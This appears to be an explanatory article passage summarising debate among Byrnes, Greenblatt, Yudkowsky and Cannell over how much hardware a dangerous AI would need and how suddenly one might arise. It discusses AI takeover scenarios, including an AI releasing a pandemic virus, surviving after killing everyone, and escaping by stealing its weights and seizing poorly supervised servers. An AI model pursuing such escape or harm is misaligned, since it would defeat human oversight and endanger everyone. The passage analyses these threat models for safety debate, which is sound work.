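Byrnes gives two answers. One is that an AI can do some kinds of harm even if other AIs are more capable. He thinks one or a few AIs with von Neumann's scientific ability could probably get a new pandemic virus made and released. A stronger AI in a data centre would prevent this only if its owners used it to prepare defences, and they might not. He compares them to today's governments, which have plenty of intelligence and power but have not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

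The amount of hardware also affects whether an AI could survive after killing everyone, since it would lose the people who supply its electricity and chips. Byrnes argues that a human-level AI running on one chip could survive with a solar panel and a remote-controlled robot that builds more robots from scrap. He admits that this would not work if controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end GPUs.

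He also answers that the first human-level AI may not appear on a large cluster. Researchers try far more ideas on small machines than on large ones. A university group or startup might find a method that improves much faster with computation than current methods do, and develop it on whatever hardware is available.

A gaming card could have handled one of the transformer's original training runs, but the transformer became powerful only on far larger machines. A new method would have to behave very differently from the transformer for its inventors to build a human-level system before a company with a thousand times more hardware copied the method.

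### How sudden could the change be?

Several replies to *Foom & Doom 1* apply Christiano's argument to Byrnes's imagined algorithm. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expects developers to have incomplete versions of the algorithm first and to combine them with language models. He predicts that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. The early versions might need a thousand times more computation than a brain, and closing that gap would take time.

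Byrnes agrees that weaker versions will exist but thinks they will attract little attention, because language models already do so much that a new method will look useless until it can do something they can't. He expects that by then it will need only zero to 30 more person-years of work to become a superintelligence. Its owners might not have released any product by that point.

Yudkowsky had made a similar point to Christiano, arguing that a technology can have predecessors that aren't useful enough to change anything. An almost critical nuclear pile existed before the first critical one, but only an hour before. The Wright brothers built earlier machines, but these were not slightly slower aeroplanes.

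The brain's history is evidence against such a threshold. Evolution keeps changes that help an animal straight away, so each step towards the human brain probably had some value by itself. A programmer who adds the same components one at a time should therefore see steady progress. Another reply is that copying works differently from evolution. Steam engines developed gradually, but someone who takes a modern one apart and rebuilds it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

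Go programs don't fully fit either view. Byrnes compares his new algorithm to AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, which needed little extra engineering to go from skilled human level to far beyond it. Greenblatt estimates that this improvement took 30 to 300 times more computation. That might take a laboratory with a large cluster a few weeks, but it could take someone with one card decades. So even if a human-level system needed little further research to improve that much, it would not necessarily do so quickly on minimal hardware.

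One commenter gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s will build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. This is a personal judgement, and he says he would go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree. He also counts the huge investment in AI as modest evidence for gradual change, because the theory of a sudden jump gave no reason to expect that investment.

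Cannell considers a sudden large gain in software efficiency unlikely because many searches have reached similar solutions. Evolution produced similar neural circuits in several distant lineages, and AI researchers later arrived at neural networks too. But this convergence is weak evidence about algorithms that neither evolution nor researchers have tried, and Cannell accepts that a fast jump is possible.

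### From a basement to a data centre

Stories about AI takeover have changed as the hardware has. In the older version, which Byrnes still considers likely, a small team builds a "brain in a box in a basement" that becomes superintelligent within days, weeks or months, in a world much like today's. Yudkowsky was the best-known advocate of that scenario, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, the fictional AI starts out on a developer's enormous cluster.

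When the AI in the book escapes, its copies run on data-centre processors that it pays for or takes over, not on a home computer. The story therefore requires stolen weights, money and enough poorly supervised servers, rather than a breakthrough that shrinks a superintelligence to one chip. Those requirements are closer to the obstacles that replication tests measure.

An escaped AI that started on a cluster also has less to gain from other people's computers. A seed AI on one PC could multiply its hardware many thousands of times by spreading to a data centre. Cannell points out that if an AI's training already took one of the world's largest supercomputers, there is no machine thousands of times larger for it to rent or break into.
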